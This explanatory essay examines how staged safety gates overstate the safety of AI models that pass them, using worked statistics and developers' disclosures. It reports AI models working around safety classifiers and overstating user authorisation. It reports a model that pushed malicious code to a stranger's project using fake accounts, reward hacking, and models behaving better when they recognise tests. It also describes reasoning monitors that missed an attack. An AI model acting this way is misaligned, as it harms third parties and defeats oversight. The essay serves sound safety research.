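# Selection effects that make models passing staged safety gates look safer than they are

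## Why a model that passes a safety test may look safer than it is

Before releasing a language model, an AI developer usually has several versions it could release, called candidates. These can include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The developer's tests include safety gates, which a candidate must pass to move to the next stage of release. Candidates pass partly because they are safe and partly because they are lucky, so the scores of those that pass tend to understate how often they fail. This can happen even when nobody cheats and the test has no flaws. Statisticians know the same effect from drug trials, auctions and investment decisions.

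Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, and each gives a harmful answer to 2% of prompts of a certain kind. The developer tests each candidate on 500 fresh prompts of that kind and passes any with six or fewer failures. Candidates average ten failures, but about 128 of them pass by chance. Those 128 average 5.2 failures, a measured rate of about 1.0%, although each still has a true failure rate of 2%.

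The 2% is the true failure rate, meaning the share of cases in which a model would misbehave if testers could run it on unlimited inputs of a stated kind. Testers can only estimate this rate, and an estimate from 500 prompts varies with the prompts drawn. This sampling noise typically moves the result by about three failures in either direction (one standard deviation), or 0.6 of a percentage point. For a candidate that the developer picked in advance, the noise would average out over many tests. It doesn't average out when the developer looks only at candidates that passed, because the pass rule excludes the draws with too many failures.

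A candidate's passing score is the failure rate measured at a gate it passed. The overstatement of safety is the true failure rate minus the passing score. In this example, it is about one percentage point, or half of the true failure rate.

This is an example of the winner's curse, the tendency of a result chosen for being good to look better than it is. It is also an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. If the developer gave the 128 passing candidates another 500 fresh prompts each, their average failure rate would rise from 1.0% to 2.0%, or ten failures each, and about 112 of them would fail the gate they had just passed. Someone who saw only the two scores might well blame the last round of training, or the users, even though the models had not changed. The rejected candidates would regress in the other direction,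 from an average of 2.14% at the gate to 2.0% on a second try.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved the general result that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In a textbook example by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, all the options are worth the same and only the errors in their estimates differ. The best-looking of three options appears better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the best-looking of 30 by about two. If the candidates above all had a true failure rate of 2%, the best-looking of three would show about 1.5% and the best-looking of 30 about 0.85%.

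The number of candidates matters a great deal when a developer picks the best one, but less when there is a fixed pass mark, because more candidates then means more passes but the same average passing score. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on bias and noise in decisions, attributes the optimizer's curse to choosing a maximum and decline after promotion to passing a threshold. Real model selection can involve both. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the usual practice as choosing among competing checkpoints on a single pass over a finite test set, because running and grading every candidate is expensive. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same statistics to language models that rewrite their own instructions.

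The example above simplifies by giving each candidate its own draw. Chen and Li stress that checkpoints trained from the same base model often succeed or fail together on the same prompts. If 30 near-copies all answered one set of 500 prompts, chance would mostly raise or lower their scores together. The best of them would then stand out less from the others, but an easy set of prompts could let nearly all of them pass at once.

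### What a gate does when candidates differ

A gate can do no good when the candidates are identical, because there is nothing for it to sort. Commenters under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that this is a corner case, and that the curse matters less the more the true values vary. In a correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed the second point, that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart.

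Suppose the developer has 300 candidates, of which 100 have a true failure rate of 1%, 100 have a rate of 2% and 100 have a rate of 3%. The gate again tests each candidate on 500 prompts and passes those with at most six failures.

| True failure rate | Candidates | Number that pass | Average passing score | Overstatement of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 76 | 0.81% | 0.19 points |
| 2% | 100 | 13 | 1.03% | 0.97 points |
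| 3% | 100 | about 1 | 1.10% | 1.90 points |
| All | 300 | 90 | 0.84% | 0.31 points |

In this example, the models that passed the gate are safer on average than the original pool, but less safe than their scores suggest. Their true failure rate averages 1.16%, compared with 2.0% for the whole pool, but their scores average 0.84%. Anyone who takes the scores at face value will expect 84 failures in 10,000 prompts and get 116, over a third more.

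The passing candidates' scores are also very close together. None can show a failure rate above 1.2%, since a seventh failure would have removed it, so a 3% model that passes looks almost the same as a 1% model. Passing scores therefore overstate safety most for the candidates the gate was meant to stop. The gate also rejected 24 of the 100 best candidates.

More prompts would help a lot. With 5,000 prompts and the same pass mark of 1.2%, only about one in 100,000 candidates with a true failure rate of 2% would pass. Rarer failures take many more prompts to detect, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, describes an example of rare misbehaviour. In internal use, Anthropic's monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had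 authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A model that misbehaved in exactly 0.01% of cases would have a 95% chance of completing a 500-prompt test with no failures.

### The stages of an AI release and of a drug trial

Luck can help a candidate model at more than one point in a real release. Companies differ in the details, but the usual order is training checkpoints, internal tests, outside tests, limited release and general release.

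Testing starts while the model is still changing. Anthropic takes "snapshots" at various points in training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, but most of the scores it publishes come from the final snapshots. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, applies its risk process to "various checkpoints or versions of a model" before and after deployment. Google ran automated and human evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro continuously during and after training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

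Internal tests come next, and some of them are gates in the strict sense. The clearest example is in the Gemini card, which reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" set by expert teams for child safety. OpenAI put a gate even earlier. Its staff could not begin using GPT-6 Astra internally until the model had been through what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "blocking alignment evaluations". After a period of restricted use, OpenAI made the model more broadly available to its staff as a coding agent.

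Outside testers usually get access to a model before the public does. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, but it also gave external evaluators different iterations of the model and considered their findings in its launch decision. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to break Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards.

A limited release may come next. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to a small group of trusted partners and kept testing it during the preview. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported that some cybersecurity customers got access to Astra first and that other paying customers were to follow. Google allows itself to skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. After general release, companies keep monitoring the model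 and see it in ordinary use on a large scale for the first time.

Many of the tests in this sequence inform a judgement and have no published pass mark. On single-turn harmful requests, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's words), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. Anthropic released the model even though this was the lowest score of the five Claude models it compared. If that test had a pass mark, it was below the scores of the four older models. A score that a developer didn't use to choose between candidates has no selection bias of its own, however many candidates there were, so the bias depends on which results the developer did use.

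Drug development has a similar sequence with more settled rules. In phase I, researchers give a new drug to a few people, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. In phase II, they give it to a larger group of patients and look for early signs that it works. In phase III, they typically compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the regulator approves the drug, monitoring continues through doctors' reports, health records and patient registries, because trial participants are relatively few and often lack the other illnesses that future patients will have.

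Each phase of a drug trial is a noisy gate, so a drug can reach phase III partly because its phase II patients happened to do well. Phase III then measures the same compound again in new patients, so any regression to the mean shows up before approval. But an AI developer can change both the model and the test between stages. If the results then get worse, it is hard to tell how much of the earlier score was luck.

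### Other reasons a tested model may disappoint

Even without luck or choice, a model can do worse in use than in testing because the test doesn't represent how the model is used. But a mismatch can also make a model look worse in testing than it would in everyday use. OpenAI builds some of its benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

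A narrow test can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a honeypot nearby, a tempting target that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in the real world, since the test covers only two planted services. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how often Astra attacks those services, but would not test its behavior in other situations.

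People may also use a model differently after release, and its true failure rate can vary greatly with the kind of input and the setting. Fable 5.1 failed the single-turn test 5.3% of the time without a system prompt, but only 0.5% of the time on Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. If customers moved from one setting to the other, the failure rate could change tenfold without any error in the original test. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI treats this result mainly as a signal about internal risk, because outside customers use the model differently.

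Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this recognition, called evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its alignment results.

A retest helps to distinguish selection bias from these problems. It runs the model that passed, unchanged, on new prompts from the same source under the same conditions. If luck improved the original score, the new score will on average be worse. But the retest will be as unrepresentative as the original test and won't reflect a change in customers, and a model that behaves well only when tested will probably do so again. Good retest results followed by bad behaviour in use therefore suggest one of these other causes rather than selection.

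The separation is not perfect, because a gate can also favor models that benefit from a test's blind spots. *Decision System Engineering* notes, in discussing the winner's curse, that when estimates carry different biases, the winner is "also selected on bias". For example, a candidate whose training happened to include many prompts in the test's style would be more likely to pass than an equally safe rival. New prompts in the same style would not expose this advantage, because the candidate would do well on those too.

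## Tracing how the released model was chosen

A score of six failures in 500 prompts looks the same whether a developer tested one version of a model or 40. Someone who wants to judge a released model therefore has to go back through its development and note each point where a test result changed what the developer did next.

Five questions cover most of these points:

1. How many candidates did the developer test? The count should include checkpoints that it tested and passed over.
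2. Which tests did it repeat? A test that it ran on 20 checkpoints allowed 20 chances of a lucky pass.
3. What did it do after a failure? It may have discarded the model, switched to another checkpoint or used the result to retrain.
4. When did it stop testing? A developer that stops as soon as the results look good is more likely to end on a lucky result than one that stops on a date it set beforehand.
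5. Which results did it publish? A developer that ran ten tests and reported the best six has made one more selection.

### What the developers disclose

AI developers publish safety frameworks, along with system cards that describe a model and its test results. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds that evaluations inform. So test results influence which models are released. It is harder to learn how often they influenced the choice of a particular model.

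Google says it tests various checkpoints of a model, but this doesn't show how many there are. Google also says Gemini 3 Pro met launch thresholds, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra went through blocking evaluations. These statements don't show how many earlier versions failed or what the companies did about them.

Claude Mythos Preview offers some evidence on when testing stopped. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners because its capabilities had grown so much. Before using it widely as an agent inside the company, Anthropic put it through a new 24-hour alignment review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A time limit helps because it doesn't depend on the results, so nobody can keep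 testing until they get a good one. But a day is a short time to find problems that arise in long tasks.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model has a section on "Risks of contamination or 'Goodharting'". Contamination means test material has leaked into training, and Goodharting means using a measure to guide decisions until it stops tracking what people wanted to measure. Anthropic also said it would use its findings on Mythos Preview to inform the release of later Claude models, so a model's selection history can begin before its own first checkpoint.

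A model's name can stay the same when the checkpoint behind it changes. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a "newer Mythos Preview checkpoint". *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, only a month after the launch of Mythos Preview. Anyone comparing scores from before and after a release should first check that both come from the same checkpoint.

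The gates can also change between models, so a list of what one model passed may not apply to the next. AISI had tested Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic's system card, but Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK testing before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic has also added tests since its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises.

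### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

In 2025 Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages for its Claude 4 models. A pseudonymous critic doubted that the methods the card described would have stopped Anthropic from releasing a misaligned model, meaning one that doesn't reliably act as its developer intends.

Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots during training and, as the critic understood it, used the results to steer training until the model passed most of them. The card stated no stopping rule, but the critic inferred that Anthropic kept training until enough tests passed and then released that checkpoint. Such a rule guarantees that the released model passes most of the tests. The model might be a "lucky roll" that happened to pass these tests, and it might fail as often as its sibling checkpoints on similar tests that weren't used to choose it.

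The critic also asked what Anthropic would have seen if the model had been deceptive and had behaved well only to get released, and suspected that the card would have looked much the same. The critic didn't think Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but very little of that confidence came from the card.

Researchers who co-wrote Anthropic's assessment replied that they had not worked this way. One accepted the description for some mundane behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, but said that for the others the team had no fixed set of tests to train against and kept looking for new ways to provoke misbehaviour. This researcher conceded that changing the tests does not remove the problem, because a team can still iterate until its best attempts stop finding anything, but thought the team had not iterated very hard against the alignment assessment for this release.

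Another co-author said the team's actual stopping rule was to continue until it was reasonably confident that no remaining issue was severe enough to delay the launch. When the team had used a lot of information from one test in training, it paid more attention to other tests, though it had not deliberately set any test aside until the end. The co-author also took some comfort from results on early snapshots and older models, reasoning that if Opus 4 were deceptive, the team would very likely have caught it slipping up at some point in its development.

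A card can also differ from the evidence behind a decision without anyone hiding anything. According to the replies, the team had learned a great deal from improvised probes, but large standard tests are much easier to write up. One co-author raised the possibility of letting neutral experts read the tens of thousands of pages of examples and small tests in the company's internal documents.

These replies make heavy selection less likely, but outsiders still have to trust the claim "not very hard", since it comes without a count of rounds. The argument from early snapshots works for a model that hides its intentions, if it had to learn to hide them gradually. It helps little with a model that is simply careless in a situation nobody tested, because the early snapshots weren't tested in it either. When Anthropic investigated the 2026 break-ins, it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned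 task or of attempts to evade oversight, yet it admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. These findings fit carelessness in an untested situation better than hidden intentions.

### Discard, switch or retrain

A developer's response to a failed test can matter more than the number of failures. A thought experiment that alignment researchers have debated online shows why. Suppose that 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test passes 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

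That figure holds if the developer saves the test for the end of training, throws away any model that fails, and trains a new one from another randomly chosen idea. Since only 18% of models pass, the developer would need between five and six attempts on average. This could be very expensive with frontier models.

An easier response is to train against the test, by penalising the model during training whenever it fails. The thought experiment assumes that every misaligned model that fails has internal parameters very similar to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then turn a failing model into a passing one without making it aligned, so nearly every model ends up passing while the aligned share stays near 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, but the 10% is a judgement about where training would lead, and was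 presented as one.

The author compared this with looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one phrase. A stranger who can do it on the spot probably speaks French. But if a poster announces the phrase and a large prize, anyone can look up the translation first.

Switching to another checkpoint falls between discarding and retraining. It doesn't teach the model to pass, but the replacement is not an independent draw, because checkpoints from one training run share most of their training. If the original failure came from that shared training, the replacement probably has the same fault and may have passed by luck. Ordinary model development also combines elements of discarding and retraining, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The author acknowledged this, but argued that in practice a test loses much less of its value when it is used to choose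 between models than when it is used in training.

One objection was that ideas for training aligned models tend to succeed or fail together. If alignment is easy, many ideas will work, and if it is hard, almost none will. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one model fails and the next passes, the chance is only 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. Each failure is evidence that the developer's whole approach doesn't work. Someone who sees only the final pass can't tell these cases apart, which is a strong reason to ask how many models failed before it.

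Other critics expected real tests to be weaker and aligned models to be rarer. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, discarding the failures raises the chance that a remaining model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. The author accepted this, and claimed only that a test does more good when a developer saves it for the end.

A longer reply disputed even that as a general rule, because training against a test can also make models better. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. In the original example, odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by nine give even odds. Suppose that training against the test raised the share of aligned models to 50% but left them only twice as likely to pass. The odds would then be 2 to 1, or a 67% chance, compared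 with 50% from discarding. So retraining is not always a mistake. But most of the confidence would then depend on the belief that the training worked, which the test could do little to check. Developers can check it with other tests that they keep out of both training and selection.

### Retraining until the warning signs stop

Anthropic's 2025 proposal *Putting up Bumpers* makes repeated retraining the core of a plan for aligning AI systems about as capable as human experts. The developer trains a model and audits it at several points, using many methods in parallel, including studying the model's internal workings and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour). If an audit finds a warning sign, staff look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. They repeat this until, as far as they can tell, the model is well aligned, but change plans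 if they keep failing in the same way. They continue to monitor the model after release.

The proposal depends on the hypothesis that the process will probably end after a reasonably small number of rounds and that a model that gets through will very likely be aligned. Anthropic was open about not being certain of either part.

This differs from penalising the model for every failed test, because staff are supposed to treat the cause, not just mask the first symptoms. They might remove a batch of badly labelled data or redesign the rewards for a training task. Anthropic gave a limited example from Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions and found reward hacking in coding tasks, where a model scores well without doing the job properly. Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not remove it, and released the model anyway.

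Selection pressure is one of the proposal's stated limitations. If a model passes only after many rounds, the developer may have selected for a model that can evade the audits. Anthropic thought it plausible that a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed audits could run thousands of rounds without much damage. With only two or three audits and some bad luck, the plan could fail after a handful of rounds.

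A rough calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model, and each model has the same independent chance of passing all the audits. If that chance is 20%, the probability that at least one passes within five attempts is 67%. If it is 1%, the probability is only 5% after five attempts, but 63% after 100. To make 1,000 attempts with a total risk of 1%, the developer would need audits that miss only about one misaligned model in 100,000. The chance of passing would also rise over time if each round of changes happened to make the model harder to catch.

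Anthropic's remedy is to add new audits late in the process, which it considers more desirable the more rounds there have been, because earlier rounds could not have selected directly against an audit that did not yet exist. It also proposes that researchers who know all the audits try to build a misaligned model that passes them. Success would show that the audits can miss a misaligned model, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety because the researchers can try only some of the many ways a model can be misaligned.

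### Gates that share a blind spot

Adding a gate helps most when it catches faults that the earlier gates miss. In the thought experiment, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models passed the first test. A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would pass 81 of the aligned models and nine of the misaligned ones, so 90% of the models that passed both would be aligned. If instead the 90 misaligned models passed the first test because of a fault that neither test detects, all 90 would pass again. The second test would still reject nine aligned models, so the share of aligned models would fall slightly, from 50% to 47%.

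Claude Mythos 5 shows how a whole set of checks can miss the same problem. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, it reported that the model had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The next month AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install.

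AISI then tested how common this behaviour was by putting eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with an in-scope target (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers told the models that earlier attempts had failed, and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. In its pre-release assessment, Anthropic had found these two models about equally well behaved. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more memory.

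Anthropic later said that it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Without such exercises, testers can't distinguish a model that would stop from one that would attack an outsider. After the incidents, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", in the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1.

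A safety gate made up of direct questions would have passed models that failed when given a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every one of these runs. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

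Monitoring the model's written reasoning has a related weakness. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that its monitors of written reasoning would have missed this, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The classifiers that Anthropic ships with Fable 5 to block cyberattacks would have stopped the upload, because they did not depend on the model's account of what it was doing.

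### Evaluation awareness as a blind spot

If a model can recognise tests, many gates can miss the same unsafe behaviour. Suppose two candidates would be equally reckless in real use, but one recognises tests and is careful during them, while the other is reckless in tests too. A gate will pass the first and stop the second. This can happen even if the developer does not want the trait and the model has no plan to deceive. If the developer then reuses the training methods that produced passing models, later generations may inherit the trait.

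Evaluation awareness has risen across several Claude models. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its most aligned model in 2025, but found it far better than earlier models at recognizing when it was being tested. Mythos Preview appears to be even more aware than Opus 4.6. This rise doesn't prove that gates have selected for awareness, because more capable models would probably get better at spotting tests anyway.

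A developer that counts only how often a model says it is being tested can wrongly conclude that the model's awareness of tests is falling. O'Brien cites AISI's finding that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

### Why the newer Claude models attacked less

In the simulated exercises that AISI reported in October 2026, the Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. The table also gives the main reason each model wrote down for not attacking.

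| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
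| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked too difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier.

The drop from 60% to 1% or less is far too large to be due to chance. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and it identified an alignment test 45% of the time when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. For the newer models, both rates were well above these. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. When they replayed the original incident, they also found that models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack.

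Anthropic has some evidence for a different explanation. In September 2026 it reported that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, had generally decreased across its released models. It hypothesised that changes in training caused the decrease, and found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether training or awareness explains the newer models' behaviour.

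Both explanations could be right, since more alignment training might make a model behave better and also make it more familiar with what an alignment test looks like. The models' written reasons can't separate the two, because a model that respects the limits of its task and a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested would both write that the attack is out of scope.

The improvement looks smaller in a second simulation, Anthropic's own version of the package-upload incident. In it, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rate for the two newer models is at least 30 times what AISI found. Both rates could be right, because the scenarios and definitions of harm differ, but the newer models are clearly not safe in every exercise of this kind.

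In Anthropic's version, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A model that recognises a test may attack more than it would in real use if it thinks its targets are fake, or less if it thinks someone is checking its alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret.

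Researchers could compare only the runs in which the models never mention a test. This would help a little, but Opus 4.6 recognised far more tests than it mentioned, and a newer model might do the same.

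## Calculating how far a passing score overstates safety

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure, but luck is easier because its effect depends on how noisy the test is, how strict the pass rule is and how much the candidates truly differ in safety. Given figures for these, we can calculate how far luck makes the average passing score overstate safety.

### One gate, step by step

Suppose the true failure rates of a developer's candidates follow a Beta(2, 98) distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. The average rate is 2%, and 95% of candidates have rates between about 0.25% and 5.5%. The gate tests each candidate on 300 fresh prompts and passes those that fail on at most three (1%).

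A Beta(2, 98) distribution has the same effect as assuming that every candidate had already failed on 2 of 100 earlier prompts. Candidates that fail on k of the 300 new prompts therefore have an average true failure rate of (2 + k) / (100 + 300).

The next step is to calculate the chance of each number of failures. The chance that a candidate has no failures is (98 × 99) / (398 × 399), or 6.1%. The chance of k + 1 failures is the chance of k failures multiplied by (k + 2) / (k + 1) and by (300 − k) / (397 − k).

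| Failures in 300 prompts | Share of all candidates | Score | Average true failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 0.00% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.33% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 0.67% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 1.00% | 1.25% |

The 36% of candidates that pass average 1.70 failures, so their average score is 0.57%. Their average true failure rate is (2 + 1.70) / 400, or 0.92%. Their scores therefore overstate safety by an average of 0.36 percentage points (calculated from unrounded rates), and their average true failure rate is about 63% higher than their average score.

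The gate still cuts the average true failure rate by more than half. But candidates that pass with three failures have an average true failure rate above the 1% pass mark. About 38% of all passing candidates have true failure rates above 1%, compared with 74% of the original pool.

### How much of the improvement is real

The passing candidates score 1.43 percentage points better than the pool's average of 2%, but they are really only 1.08 points better, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement is luck.

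These fractions come from the test's reliability, which is the share of variation in measured scores due to real differences between candidates. Here the true failure rates have a variance of 1.94 squared percentage points, and sampling noise adds 0.65. The reliability is therefore 1.94 / 2.59, or 75%. For this pool, the reliability of a test with n prompts simplifies to n / (n + 100).

The general rule is:

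overstatement of safety = (1 − reliability) × (pool average − average passing score)

In the example, this is 0.25 × 1.43, or 0.36 points. The rule is exact for the beta distribution used here and for normally distributed scores with normally distributed errors. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of health research, found eight studies that proposed formulas to correct for regression to the mean. Several of the formulas use the same principle, moving a measured value towards the population average by an amount that depends on how well repeat measurements agree.

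A developer can estimate the test's reliability by testing all its candidates twice on separate sets of fresh prompts and correlating the two sets of scores. The calculation has to include candidates that failed the gate, because the passing scores span a narrow range and on their own would make the test look less reliable than it is. An outsider who sees only the released model's score has to assume values for both the reliability and the pool average.

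The rule also helps in judging changes made after a gate. *Regression toward the mean*, a paper on separating this effect from the effect of a treatment, uses the equation for the expected second measurement as a baseline and attributes any further change to the treatment. Suppose the passing candidates scored 0.57% at the gate, and after the developer retrains them they average 0.80% on fresh prompts. The retraining probably helped, even though 0.80% is worse than their gate score, because without it they would have averaged 0.92%.

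### The formula for a pass mark

For scores that are roughly normal, there is a formula that doesn't require counting each possible result. Take one candidate with true failure rate p, and let e be the standard deviation of its test score and c the highest score that passes. The gate removes every result above c, so the remaining results follow what statisticians call a truncated normal distribution. The mean of that distribution gives:

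overstatement of safety = e × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (c − p) / e

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which equals the candidate's chance of passing. If the candidate's true rate is one standard deviation worse than the pass mark, it has a 16% chance of passing. When it passes, its score is on average 1.53 standard deviations better than its true rate.

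For the earlier gate that allowed six failures in 500 prompts, the formula gives a 2% candidate an overstatement of 1.01 points, close to the exact 0.97. (The calculation puts the pass mark at 6.5 failures, because real counts are whole numbers and the normal curve is continuous.)

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, studied a similar gate in science, where researchers pay attention only to results that reach statistical significance. They proved that this makes effects look too large. The exaggeration grows with the noise and with the strictness of the threshold, and it shrinks as the true effect gets larger. They also proved that if a study had less than about an even chance of reaching significance and reached it anyway, the usual 95% confidence interval will contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

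Confidence intervals can fail badly at a safety gate too. A candidate with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 2% chance of passing the 300-prompt gate. If it passes with three failures, a standard 95% interval has an upper limit of about 2.9%, and with fewer failures the upper limit is lower. The interval therefore misses the true failure rate whenever this candidate passes.

For a whole pool, the calculation uses the pool average μ and the standard deviation σ of all the measured scores, with z = (c − μ) / σ:

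average passing score = μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z)

average true failure rate = μ − reliability × σ × φ(z) / Φ(z)

The difference between the two is (1 − reliability) × σ × φ(z) / Φ(z). *How much of the placebo 'effect' is really statistical regression?* (Senn, 1988) gives the equivalent expression for patients selected for high readings, correcting a formula in a 1983 paper.

Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, checked these formulas on simulated medical costs averaging $5,000 per person. Linden selected the fifth of people with the highest costs. Their average cost fell in the second year without any treatment, by $1,417 when the correlation between the two years was 0.25 and by $472 when it was 0.75. The formulas matched both results almost exactly.

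The formula's predictions were much less accurate on real data with a skewed distribution. From 118 people who had received no health coaching, Linden selected the 34 with the lowest scores on a survey of physical health. Three months later, their average had risen by 8.28 points, while the formula predicted a rise of only 3.38.

Failure rates near zero are also skewed. In the running example, the normal formula gives an average passing score of 0.14% and an average true failure rate of 0.61%, when the correct values are 0.57% and 0.92%. The formula is wrong here because a normal curve with this average and spread puts about a tenth of the scores below zero. It exaggerates the overstatement of safety in this example, whereas it underestimated the change for Linden's survey group. For rare failures, counting the possible results, as in the table above, is safer.

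### Choosing the best of several candidates

Releasing whichever candidate scores best creates a bias that Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Erwann Rogard, Hao Lu and Andrew Gelman independently published a related analysis of decision trees a year later.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, with unbiased tests, the best-scoring candidate's score is either right or too good on average. That candidate's score is at least as good as the truly safest candidate's, but its true failure rate is at least as high. Its score therefore overstates its safety by at least as much as the safest candidate's score overstates that candidate's safety. The test results don't affect which candidate is truly safest, so unbiased tests score the safest candidate correctly on average.

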